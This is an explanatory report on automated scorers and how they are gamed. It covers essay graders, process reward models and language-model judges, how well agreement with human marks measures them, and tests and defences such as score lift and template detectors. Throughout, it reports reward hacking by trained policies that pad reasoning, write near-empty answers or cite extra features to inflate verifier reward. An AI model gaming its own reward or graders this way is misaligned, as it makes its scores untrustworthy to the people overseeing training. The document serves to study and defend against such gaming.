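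Some indirect evidence suggests that a cap removes the incentive to pad. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy with a fixed bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. The bonus was the same for three lines as for thirty, so the policy had no reason to keep adding them. It wrote about six lines on average. Its correct answers had more lines than its wrong ones (6.5 compared with 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic. Empty padding would not produce this pattern, although the policy might have found subtler tricks.

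The best results for a full marking scheme come from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Their reward model scores the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. They wanted to stop policies from taking "miracle steps", which are jumps to a correct answer with no valid derivation.

Compared with outcome-only training, the rubric reward reduced miracle steps by 71%. At least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem had both the right answer and sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, up from 26.7%. These results show that a policy can learn a lot from judgements of its reasoning without a reward for each step. But the comparison is with outcome checks, so they don't show how a rubric would compare with a PRM that has a good aggregation rule.

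Marking schemes can also be gamed, particularly when a language model writes them. The experts who reviewed AI-written schemes for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation* found that many gave credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, and called this the most significant issue to fix. A policy could exploit such a scheme by listing every theorem that might be relevant, much as Simmons's son listed keywords for Edgenuity. A mark for using a lemma to prove something specific would be harder to earn this way.

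The AI-written schemes also tended to follow the official solution, so a student who made progress by another route could lose marks. On one olympiad problem, the official scheme avoided this by giving credit for how strong a result the student proved, whatever the method. This matters even more in training, because a scheme tied to one method would train the policy to stop trying other methods.

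Subjects without a single right answer need looser criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional points, plus common pitfalls. The more general a criterion is, the more the score depends on how the judge interprets the answer, which reintroduces the flaws of language-model judges.

Developers who want to keep scoring individual steps can at least stop the policy from choosing where steps begin and end. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a trace into steps by counting tokens, so the policy's line breaks have no effect. A step gets credit only if it makes the model more confident of the correct answer than any earlier step did, so repeating a useful step gets no credit.

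That method needs the correct answer, and a good marking scheme usually needs a worked solution. For exam-style problems, where both exist, a capped marking scheme could probably replace free step counts and would prevent most of the tricks described here. It would help much less on unsolved problems, where developers have the strongest reason to want a PRM.

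## Why did agreement with human graders hide these weaknesses, and which tests reveal them?

Agencies usually judge a scorer by how closely its marks match human marks on responses that people wrote in good faith. A scorer can do very well on this comparison and still be easy to game. In an invented example, five students write honest essays, a teacher marks them from 1 to 5, and a program scores each essay by dividing its word count by 100.

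| Essay length | Teacher's mark | Program's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 1 |
| 200 words | 2 | 2 |
| 300 words | 3 | 3 |
| 400 words | 5 | 4 |
| 500 words | 4 | 5 |

The program only counts words, yet its marks correlate at 0.9 with the teacher's, well above the 0.71 that Page's thirty features achieved. If the student who wrote 200 words pastes the essay in twice, the program's mark rises from 2 to 4. If the weakest student pastes in the 100-word essay five times, the program gives it a 5. Assuming the teacher still gives it a 1, that single essay lowers the correlation to 0.12.

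Length and quality rise together in the honest essays. None of them is both long and bad, so agreement with human graders can't distinguish a program that measures quality from one that counts words. A student who knows the program counts words can easily write a long bad essay. Similarly, e-rater agreed with human readers far more often on ordinary GRE essays than on essays that experts wrote to trick it. A scorer that agrees better with human graders can even be easier to fool. The neural network that Ding, Riordan and colleagues tested matched human markers more closely than their simpler scorer, but accepted twice as much nonsense.

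### The dispute over a vendor comparison

The best-known claim that machines mark as well as people rested entirely on agreement with human graders. In April 2012, Mark Shermis of the University of Akron presented a study, written with Ben Hamner, that compared scorers from nine vendors, including ETS, on about 22,000 pieces of writing from school exams in six American states. Trained readers had already marked the writing, and Shermis and Hamner concluded that the machines' scores were similar to the readers'. The Hewlett Foundation sponsored the competition behind the study, and newspapers and university press offices reported the result widely.

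Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner, “Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring”*, argues that the data don't support this conclusion and that the two researchers should consider retracting it. One objection is that the study never defined what the scores were meant to measure. Four of the eight sets of responses came from questions about a text that pupils had read, and the marking guides for these sets rewarded understanding of the text rather than writing ability. In five sets the average response was under 175 words, which is closer to a paragraph than an essay.

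A more technical objection is that the study measured agreement differently for humans and machines. It compared the two human readers with each other, but compared the machines with a "resolved" score that combined the readers' marks. In four of the eight sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two marks. A machine trained on resolved scores can learn to round up, while a reader marking independently has no reason to. On one of these sets, the two readers gave exactly the same mark to 59% of responses, and the typical machine matched the resolved score on 68%. These percentages measure different things, so the machine's higher figure doesn't by itself show that it did better than the readers.

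On one question the resolved score was just the first reader's mark, so the second reader and the machines had the same target and could be compared fairly. The second reader matched that mark on 76% of essays for ideas and organisation and on 73% for grammar and spelling. The best of the nine machines matched it on 70% and 69%. This is only one question, but it suggests that people had a modest advantage over even the best machine.

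Perelman also points out that the study made 405 comparisons without testing for statistical significance, so some machines would have beaten the readers by luck. Shermis later told a reporter that the vendors had required that there be no such tests. On the evidence, Perelman is right that the study did not establish equal accuracy.

We can't learn much about gaming from either side's figures, because the responses came from exams that people had marked, so the pupils presumably weren't writing for a machine. Even a perfectly fair comparison would have had the same limitation as the five essays in the table. One of Perelman's examples is more relevant. An exam question was about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the marking notes listed obstacles such as flammable gases, violent air currents and laws banning airships from the area. Perelman is fairly confident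 that a program counting these key phrases would match the readers well. But the program would also have the same weakness as Edgenuity's scorer, and agreement figures wouldn't reveal it.

### Benchmarks for process reward models

Researchers often test a PRM on *ProcessBench*, the set of expert-marked solutions that Tiwari and colleagues altered. The Qwen team at Alibaba built it (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Twelve openly available language models wrote 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each. Three experts had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree.

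A PRM has to find the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. A usual way to get this answer from step scores, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) follows, is to take the first step that scores below 0.5. The benchmark's main figure, called F1, is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the PRM's accuracy on solutions with an error and b is its accuracy on solutions without one. A PRM that approves every step has b = 1 and a = 0, so its F1 is 0. This makes ProcessBench a much harder test to pass by accident than a correlation with essay marks.

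A correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, compared with 32% and 52% in two olympiad-level sets.

But ProcessBench's solutions are ordinary attempts at the problems, from twelve models that nobody had trained to score well on the PRMs under test. The benchmark also removes the policy's control over where steps begin and end. The models divided their solutions very unevenly, so the team removed all the line breaks and had another model insert new ones. This was a sensible way to give the experts comparable steps to mark, but it means the results don't show how a PRM would respond to a policy that splits one calculation into ten steps or writes a whole solution as one.

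Another gap is that the task rarely tests a PRM on the empty replies that several policies learned to write. The experts counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, but a natural attempt at a problem almost never stops after its opening sentence. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has the best overall result on ProcessBench of the PRMs compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. The Qwen PRM that gave Tiwari and colleagues' policy full reward for a single empty sentence appears to come from the same series.

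*RewardBench 2* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about reward models that score whole responses. Accuracy on its benchmark predicted performance in best-of-N selection well. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because results also depended on training details. One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N selection chooses among ordinary attempts much like those in a benchmark, while training produces new kinds of text. The paper advises developers to adapt the recipe of a high-ranking reward model to their own training rather than use the model as is.

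Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies also validated general-purpose language-model judges mostly by their correlation with human ratings, and they question whether those ratings were sound enough for this. Later studies using one well-known collection of rated summaries gave the judges definitions of "fluency" that differed from the one the human raters had used, and scales that ran to 3, 5, 10 or 100 points. A judge's scores can correlate with human ratings under these conditions, but it is hard to know which quality both are measuring.

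Agreement with human graders may reflect something superficial. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple predictors to five public sets of labels, using only surface features of the responses, such as length. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, whereas guessing between two responses would reproduce about half. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot comparisons.

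Controlling for length does not always solve this. Another set, RewardBench, was built so that the preferred response was never longer than the rejected one, but choosing the shorter response was then right 59.7% of the time.

### Changing the responses and scoring them again

A more direct test is to game the scorer deliberately and see how much its scores rise. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) proposed that agencies do this before putting a scorer into use, and tried it on short-answer scorers from a later round of the Hewlett competition. ETS also patented the method, which Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describe in detail in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*.

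The tester collects N real responses, R₁ to R_N, and scores them. Then a program makes the same gaming change, T, to every response, and the scorer marks the changed versions. The score lift is the average difference:

score lift = (1/N) × Σ [Score(T(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ)]

In the invented example, suppose all five students paste in their essays twice and the program's scale has no upper limit. The program now gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation with the teacher's marks is still 0.9, because doubling every mark doesn't affect correlation. The score lift is 3 points, since the average rises from 3 to 6.

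The method also needs no new human marking, because the tester chooses changes that cannot improve the content, such as repeating the response or adding words from the question. Any substantial rise in score is therefore undeserved.

Real candidates can combine tricks, so the patent also describes a search for the worst combination:

worst lift = the largest score lift over all combinations of changes and amounts

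ETS tried this with three scorers on ten questions. It repeated each response up to two extra times, added as many as 30 words from the question, and added as many as 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. Combining the amounts it tried gave 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 versions of each response, including the original. For one scorer, the best combination raised the average score by more than a point on four of the ten questions, which is a lot for a short answer that often has only three or four possible marks.

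Repeating the response two extra times raised the same scorer's marks by only 0.18 points on average. A tester who tried only this trick and averaged across questions could easily have concluded that the scorer was fairly safe. All three scorers gave some undeserved credit for words copied from the question.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three changes with seven, five and six possible amounts already give 210. The patent therefore suggests shortcuts, such as skipping five repetitions if four scored lower than three. This saves time but can miss a combination that works only at large amounts.

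Besides essays, Higgins and colleagues' patent mentions scorers for "show your work" mathematics problems and architectural drawings, though all its results are for written answers. PRMs score mathematical work of this kind, so a developer could test one in almost the same way, by altering finished solutions, scoring them again and checking whether the scores rise. Walsh and Ivan later used such tests with repeated and padded responses, as did Tiwari and colleagues in part of their benchmark.

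Score lift has two limits that matter especially for PRMs. It measures only the changes on the tester's list, while a policy in training can find others. It is also an average, so losses on some responses can cancel out gains on others, even though a student or a policy would repeat only the changes that raised the score.

### Testing in both directions

A scorer that gives every response the same mark has a score lift of zero but is useless. A complete test therefore checks that the score stays the same when an edit preserves the meaning and changes when an edit alters it.

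In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three neural essay scorers on essays from the Hewlett competition and found that marks changed too little after some edits and too much after others. The scorers' agreement with human markers was between 0.74 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect, which matched the best published systems at the time. Yet deleting the 40% of words that had the least influence on one scorer's marks changed those marks by less than 1%, even though the remaining text was no longer grammatical. Shuffling the sentences changed the three scorers' marks by an average of 2%, 3% and 10%. Where a mark changed, it was about as likely to rise as to fall, so measuring only the average rise would hide these changes.

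By contrast, adding just a few words could raise marks a lot. The researchers used the scorers' internals to search for short strings of words that would raise marks. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to the essays on one question raised one scorer's marks by an average of half the scale. Strings found on one question often worked on others. Two experienced language-test raters compared a sample of altered essays with the originals. They said that deleting or shuffling text should lower the mark, and that adding these strings should lower it slightly.

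Rare words of the kind that BABEL uses did not help here. Words such as "forbearance" and "propinquity" counted against an essay, while "celebration" and "demonstration" counted for it. Perelman's results came from other scorers, so this doesn't contradict them. But it shows that tricks that work on one scorer may fail on another, so testers need to search again for each scorer.

Chen and colleagues turned the two requirements into a pair of measurements. They call them invariance and sensitivity:

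- invariance = the share of meaning-preserving changes after which the verdict stays the same
- sensitivity = the share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Seven language-model judges assessed whether scientific claims from four fields went further than their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the style, while others changed what was being claimed. For example, an edit might extend "may improve performance in this basin" to all basins, or remove the "may". Human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict, because using a language model for this would have meant testing models against their own judgments.

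The judges almost always ignored changes of style, as they should (average invariance 0.945), but they missed about two thirds of the changes in meaning (average sensitivity 0.319). They would have scored very well on a test that measured only bias towards length or formatting.

Combining invariance and sensitivity into a single figure would not reliably reveal this. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse, so both average 0.5 even though neither is judging anything. Developers can also trade one quality for the other by moving the cut-off between verdicts, so Chen and colleagues compared the judges' sensitivity at similar levels of invariance.

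All seven judges detected when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases better than they detected when it had been made more confident, with an average sensitivity gap of 0.121. With such a judge, a policy could score higher by sounding more certain, as long as it didn't broaden its claims.

These edits were deliberately small, and some of the low sensitivity may come from judges that detected a change but did not lower their grade enough to cross the cut-off. The study also tested claims in prose rather than steps in a proof, but its design suits mathematics well. Renaming a variable throughout a proof should not change a PRM's score, while changing one minus sign to a plus usually should. Tiwari and colleagues' eight alterations also divide into those that should change the score and those that should not.

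### Measuring a verifier before training against it

Static tests of either kind don't show whether a weakness will matter once training begins. To find out, researchers need to know the true quality of everything the policy writes during training, which they usually can't measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate that quality exactly.

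The task is to explain decisions made by access rules, which determine whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Each case has ten features, such as which tool the agent wants to use and who is asking. There are 124,416 possible cases, and a program can check them all to find which features settle a given decision. The policy writes an explanation that cites some of the features. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (how fully the explanation covers a set of features that settles the decision). If three features settle a decision and an explanation cites those three and five others, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1, and its combined score is 0.55.

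The researchers then built worse verifiers, their term for the programs that supply the reward. Before any training, they wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and paired them. They measured each verifier's selection error, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half.

The word-counting program makes errors more often on pairs that include a padded essay. The five honest essays make ten pairs, and the program gets only one wrong, the pair of 400 and 500 words, so its selection error is 0.1. If a student pastes in the 200-word essay twice, the result still deserves a 2 and forms four pairs with essays of different quality. The program gets one of these wrong and ties on another, which counts as half an error, so its error on these pairs is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

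They also recorded whether each verifier scored too high or too low on average, and called those that scored too high "optimistic". Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each verifier for 150 steps. The policy's true score was 0.731 before training.

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
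| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision itself right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Exact score with 5% random errors in reading each feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Language model reads which features are cited | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Where the table has two scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds. The language model's selection error comes from a second set of explanations, based on the training cases.

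The clearest case of gaming involved the verifier that checks whether the cited features are enough. Citing extra features can never make them insufficient, so this verifier can't penalise padding. In the first run, the policy learned to cite about seven or eight features, and its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Its explanations did not get longer, so a check on word count would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier can't penalise extra features either, and the policy exploited it in the same way.

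Checking only the decision was no better than chance at choosing between explanations, but the policy did not game it. Almost every attempt already had the right decision and earned full reward, so in 137 of the 150 steps the policy had no difference in reward to learn from.

Random errors lowered the true score about as much as padding did. But the noisy verifier's own scores were also low, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. With the optimistic verifiers, the reward kept rising.

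Using a language model as part of the verifier did no measurable harm. The policy's final score was 0.865, almost the same as the 0.871 average with the exact score. The researchers had informally expected the policy to game the model, because the model's scores early in training were too generous, but the model's low selection error pointed to a harmless result. But the model had a much narrower job than a PRM, since it only read which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from them. The result also comes from a single run with one model.

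Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results with a formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is how far the true score ends below the score from exact training. Its expected value is β × s × u, where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that change the policy. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and a short trial run is enough to estimate u. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the expected damage is 0.18 for an optimistic verifier and 0.08 for a pessimistic one. The coin-toss verifier did relatively little damage because its u was under 0.1, though the formula underestimates the damage in that run by about half.

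The researchers fitted this formula after the first set of runs, so those runs don't test it. They then repeated the experiment with different software and a second language model. Training against the "enough features" verifier lowered the true score in all ten new runs, clearly in seven. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error. But the damage was between 0.02 and 0.10, down from 0.22 in the original experiment, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. Selection error therefore seems useful for predicting which verifiers are dangerous, but not how much harm they will do.

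The method also needs a way to know the truth, and few tasks have a program that can calculate it. The policies were small and the explanations simple, so it is uncertain how well the result extends to long mathematical reasoning. Even with exact scoring, an overall figure can mislead. When the researchers tried the padding policy on real access rules, its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest of all the versions they tested, but its combined score of 0.779 was the highest, because citing nearly everything lowered precision only slightly on those rules.

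### A score lift for four reasoning traces

Score lift is the easiest of these tests to run on a PRM because it needs no true scores. In this invented example, a PRM has scored four solutions with three steps each. The tester then adds three steps that only restate the question to the end of each solution, and the PRM gives each added step 0.9. The original scores don't change, because a PRM ignores later steps when scoring a step. The developer averages the step scores to score each solution.

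| Trace | Final answer | Step scores | Mean | Mean after padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | Right | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| C | Wrong | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| D | Wrong | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | +0.25 |

The score lift is (0 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.11. Wrong solutions gain 0.20 on average and right ones gain 0.025, so it is worth calculating the lift separately for weak and strong traces.

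Using the lowest step score as the solution's score removes this lift, because the added steps never score below the worst original one. But the tester should also try a change that could exploit the new rule, such as deleting everything after the first step. The next table gives the score lift for each change under both rules, assuming the added steps still score 0.9 when they follow a shortened solution.

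| Change | Lift with the mean | Lift with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Add three restatements | 0.11 | 0 |
| Keep only the first step | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Keep only the first step, then add three restatements | 0.21 | 0.33 |

With the mean, combining the changes raises the score more than either change alone, just as a student might gain more by both repeating an answer and adding words from the question. With the minimum, shortening a trace can be enough. Trace C, cut off before its mistake, scores 0.9, while the complete and correct trace B scores 0.7.

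## Can gamed answers be detected, or scorers trained to resist them?

A testing agency can respond to gaming by building a separate program to detect gamed answers, or by retraining the scorer on examples of them. Both methods work well against tricks the developers already know, but are less reliable against new ones. This is a serious limit when a policy writes the answers, because it can change its tricks within one training run.

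### Advisory flags

An advisory flag warns that a response is unusual and that the machine should not score it alone. Perelman lists e-rater's flags as covering essays that are too repetitive, off topic, too short or too long, that restate the question, or that have a structure the program can't analyse. In high-stakes tests, a flagged essay usually goes to a person. E-rater gives no score to an essay flagged for repeated text, according to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014).

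A useful advisory flag picks out essays that the machine is likely to score differently from human raters. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, checked e-rater's flags on four writing tasks and found that some picked out such essays more consistently than others. On three of the tasks, e-rater had little difficulty, and its scores were reasonably close to the human ones. Honest but unusual essays can also cause disagreement, so the study is better evidence about unreliable scores than about gaming.

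When Cahill and colleagues scored their BABEL essays with the 2014 version of e-rater, it flagged none of them. These nonsense essays presumably had none of the listed faults, since they were long enough, varied enough and full of words related to the question. But Perelman reports that one BABEL essay got a zero as off topic on the GRE practice site, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

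Developers keep having to add to the list of flags. ETS's *AI assisted writing implications for automated scoring* explains that e-rater scored AI-generated essays higher than human raters did, and that the check before scoring now needs to recognise such essays where a test forbids them. By contrast, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study*, on the state's school tests, suggests that responses flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary might no longer need to go to a human rater.

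### A detector for BABEL essays

Cahill and colleagues closed the gap with a detector that flags BABEL text. It uses the features that e-rater already computes for scoring, but combines them differently. In e-rater's weighted sum, very rare vocabulary can only raise the score. The detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, with their results combined by majority vote. A tree can test whether an essay's vocabulary is rarer than a student's would ever be and, if so, count it as a sign of nonsense.

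The researchers trained the detector on 165,070 essays, just over half of them from BABEL, and tested it on another 41,260. It classified all the test essays correctly, but the test was easy. All the nonsense essays came from one generator and answered the same 100 questions as the training essays, and their vocabulary did not overlap with that of the real essays.

The detector also flagged only about one in 5,000 real exam essays. One flagged essay calls a reading passage "the perusing entry". The writer may have swapped ordinary words for rarer ones. If so, the detector caught a milder form of the tactic, but one example doesn't show that it would do so regularly.

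Perelman's objection that the detector flags only one generator's essays has not been answered, because nobody tested it on essays by people who memorise long words and inflate ordinary sentences.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure that doesn't depend on rare words. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and averaged the similarity of every pair of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five writing tasks, and real essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups hardly overlapped on four tasks. They overlapped considerably on the fifth, which asks candidates to compare two sources, so any cut-off that caught most BABEL essays there would also flag many real ones. The measure could catch other kinds of nonsense, but padding that stays on topic would pass easily.

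ETS planned to build the BABEL flag into e-rater, and Cahill and colleagues received a patent on the method in December 2023.

### Pearson's template detector

Few candidates could produce BABEL text in an exam, but many use templates, which are memorised texts with gaps they fill in to fit the question. Pearson found that templates were by far the most common way of gaming PTE Academic, its computer-marked English test for people who want to study or work abroad. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes Pearson's response.

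One essay template begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and leaves gaps for the topic. Another, for describing a picture aloud, is mostly a list of colours and numbers, and some candidates choose which colours to mention before they see the picture.

PTE Academic has given zero to off-topic and unintelligible responses since its launch in 2009. But newer templates can seem relevant to almost any topic, and they were hard for both the software and expert raters to recognise. In 2022, Pearson added template detectors for one writing task and two speaking tasks.

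To build the essay detector, the developers compared many responses and extracted recurring passages. Researchers checked that the collection did not include ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion", which a good essay may need. They could trace every template in it to a test-preparation website or forum. For the speaking tasks, people compiled the collection by hand.

The detector measures how similar a response is to known templates, how densely it uses them, how much original content it has and how coherent it is. A model trained on human judgements turns these measurements into a gaming score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that a human rater would be more likely to call the response gamed. If the score is above a set threshold, the candidate gets zero for that response. The 2022 system did not require a person to confirm the zero.

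Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, explain how the matching works in a detector for the same test's essays. Their program slides a short window along the response and compares each sequence of words with the templates and the question, allowing for small differences in spelling. Suppose that a candidate writes 250 words, of which 170 match a template, another 30 come from the question and 50 match neither. The model then uses six numbers:

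| Words in the response | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not from a template | 80 | 32% |
| Not from the question | 220 | 88% |
| From neither | 50 | 20% |

The program also cuts templates into smaller pieces, because candidates mix parts of different ones. This design lets the developers add a template to the list without retraining the model. A language model such as BERT, trained directly on marked responses, would tend to memorise the templates in its training data and miss new ones.

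### The 16 essays that only the machine flagged

Before using the essay detector, Pearson had two people independently judge 2,000 randomly chosen essays without seeing the gaming scores. They agreed on 1,530, or 76.5%. The machine had flagged 16 essays that both people passed. Reviewers rechecked the 16, found that all contained a lot of text from known templates, and agreed with the machine. Pearson therefore reported no confirmed false alarms. For the speaking tasks, the two raters agreed on 823 of 1,000 responses, and the machine flagged none that both had passed.

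The reviewers may well have been right. Raters can't recognise a template they haven't seen before, and Samant and colleagues say that raters often give the benefit of the doubt the first time. A match with a known template is evidence, and the original raters didn't have it.

But this kind of review was unlikely to find a mistake, because the reviewers used the same criterion as the machine, which was whether the essay contained template text. Under Pearson's own rule, human raters lower a mark for template text only if the original part of the response also fails to answer the question adequately or make an honest attempt at it. Hughes and Clesham don't report that the 16 essays met this further condition, and any that didn't should not have got zero.

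Hughes and Clesham give the 16 essays as about 1% of the 1,530, but that total includes essays that both raters judged to be gamed. The risk to an honest candidate depends on the share of honest essays that the machine flags, which is higher. If half of the 1,530 were honest, for example, it would be 16 out of 765, or 2.1%. The comparison also leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where a zero would be hardest to justify.

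Samant and colleagues report how much gaming their detector misses, which the earlier validation does not. They trained the detector on 213 responses and tested it on another 106, of which human labellers had marked 55 as heavily templated.

| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily templated | 32 | 23 |
| Little or no template text | 0 | 51 |

The detector raised no false alarms, but it caught only 58% of the heavily templated essays. Some of the essays it missed used templates that were not on its list, and others had less template text than the ones it caught. The researchers had chosen a cautious threshold, which makes sense when a flag can lose someone a visa. But the test included only 51 honest essays, so the detector could have a false-alarm rate of 5% and still have flagged none of them.

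A detector trained on human labels is also limited by how consistent those labels are. When Pearson had two people judge whether each of 4,000 responses contained template text, they agreed on 77%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.45, where 1 is perfect. The hardest responses to judge were probably those that began with a template and continued with the candidate's own writing. Pearson has since brought in human raters to help with such cases on the speaking tasks.

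### Coaches change their templates

After Pearson released its first model, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them, and recent responses and social media confirmed this. Influencers and forums were telling candidates that the "algorithm had changed" and recommending different texts.

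Pearson added the new templates to its list and updated the model. The flagged share jumped with each release, then fell until the next one. The published graph covers several months but leaves out the exact dates and percentages, so readers can't calculate how quickly a release lost its effect.

Pearson now works on detection continuously. Its staff monitor websites and social media for new templates, and software searches large samples of real responses for unusually similar text. Pearson adds what they find to the list in small updates and revises the detection model less often. Hughes and Clesham expect candidates to learn to game new question types too, as long as so much depends on the result.

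The detector may have done some good even where it failed to catch people. Samant and colleagues found that online advice increasingly told candidates that a template alone would not get a high score, and that they should answer the actual question, put more than single words in the gaps and check their grammar. Following this advice takes some knowledge of English, so the new strategy is at least closer to what the test is meant to measure. However, the researchers judged the change in advice from the videos they saw, and did not measure whether candidates' English improved.

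### Training a scorer on gamed answers

Retraining a scorer can remove the reward for a trick, which reduces the need to identify who used it. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tried this on a scorer for American medical exams in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025). Most of them worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops such exams.

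A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The scorer finds the human-marked answer most similar to the new one and, if the two are similar enough, gives the new answer the same mark. Its F1 score on real answers is 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers imitated three strategies that a student who doesn't know the answer might use: copying words from the description of the patient, summarising the description, or listing several diagnoses in the hope that one is right. The exam's rules count such a list as wrong even if it includes the correct diagnosis. They then trained the scorer on real answers, plus gamed answers labelled as wrong. In one experiment, the training data included all three strategies. In another, it included only two, and the researchers tested the scorer on the third. The table shows how many gamed answers the scorer accepted.

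| Strategy | Before training | Trained on all three strategies | Trained on only the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy words from the description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summarise the description | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| List right and wrong diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on all three strategies worked very well, and the scorer remained just as accurate on real answers. More surprisingly, it learned to reject most lists of diagnoses even when it had seen none in training. But when it had not trained on copied words, it accepted them slightly more often than before.

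Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues suggest that training on the most successful tricks gives the most protection against others. The result for copied words doesn't fit this explanation, because that scorer had trained on the most successful trick. The amount of training data is another possible explanation. The researchers created 14,657 answers with copied words but fewer than 600 of each other kind. When they left out the copied words, the scorer trained on about a thousand gamed answers, compared with more than 10,000 in the other two cases.

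The scorer might also have learned to use length as a new proxy. A real answer is often just the name of a disease, while a summary or a list of diagnoses is usually longer. A scorer that marked down long answers would reject both and lose little accuracy on real answers. The researchers did not test this, but it would be easy to check with very short gamed answers.

Combining the scorer with four other language models trained on medical or scientific text helped a little more. The acceptance rates for strategies left out of training were then 4.0%, 2.9% and 6.8%, all lower than before any training.

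The researchers also had GPT-4, without special training, mark 100 answers of each kind. It accepted only 1% of the lists and 3% of the summaries, but 11% of the answers with copied words. In some of those cases, it seems to have inferred the diagnosis from the question and credited the student with it, as the grader tested by Deng and colleagues did with nearly empty answers. The two types of scorer therefore had opposite weaknesses, which is a reason to repeat the tests whenever an agency changes its scorer. All of the gamed answers were simulated, and real students may think of better ones.

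### Training a PRM against a generator of errors

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues chose their tricks in advance. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead trained a second model, the generator, to find errors that a PRM would miss. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and changes it, and the PRM judges whether the changed step is right. A program determines the true answer by comparing the step with the original, for example by checking whether two equations are equivalent. The two models then receive these rewards:

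| What happens | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong and the PRM accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| The step is wrong and the PRM rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| The step is still right and the PRM accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| The step is still right and the PRM rejects it | −1 | −1 |

The penalty for a step that is still correct stops the generator from making harmless changes to get the PRM's approval. Training alternates between the two models, five updates at a time. Half of the PRM's training data consists of correct steps, and the other half comes from current and earlier versions of the generator. Without the earlier versions, the PRM might stop detecting old errors, and the generator could return to them.

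The errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, the player rolls a die whose faces change depending on whether the first roll is odd or even. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 in each case (1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one) but took a simple average, which gives 1/4. The even case is twice as likely, so the right answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

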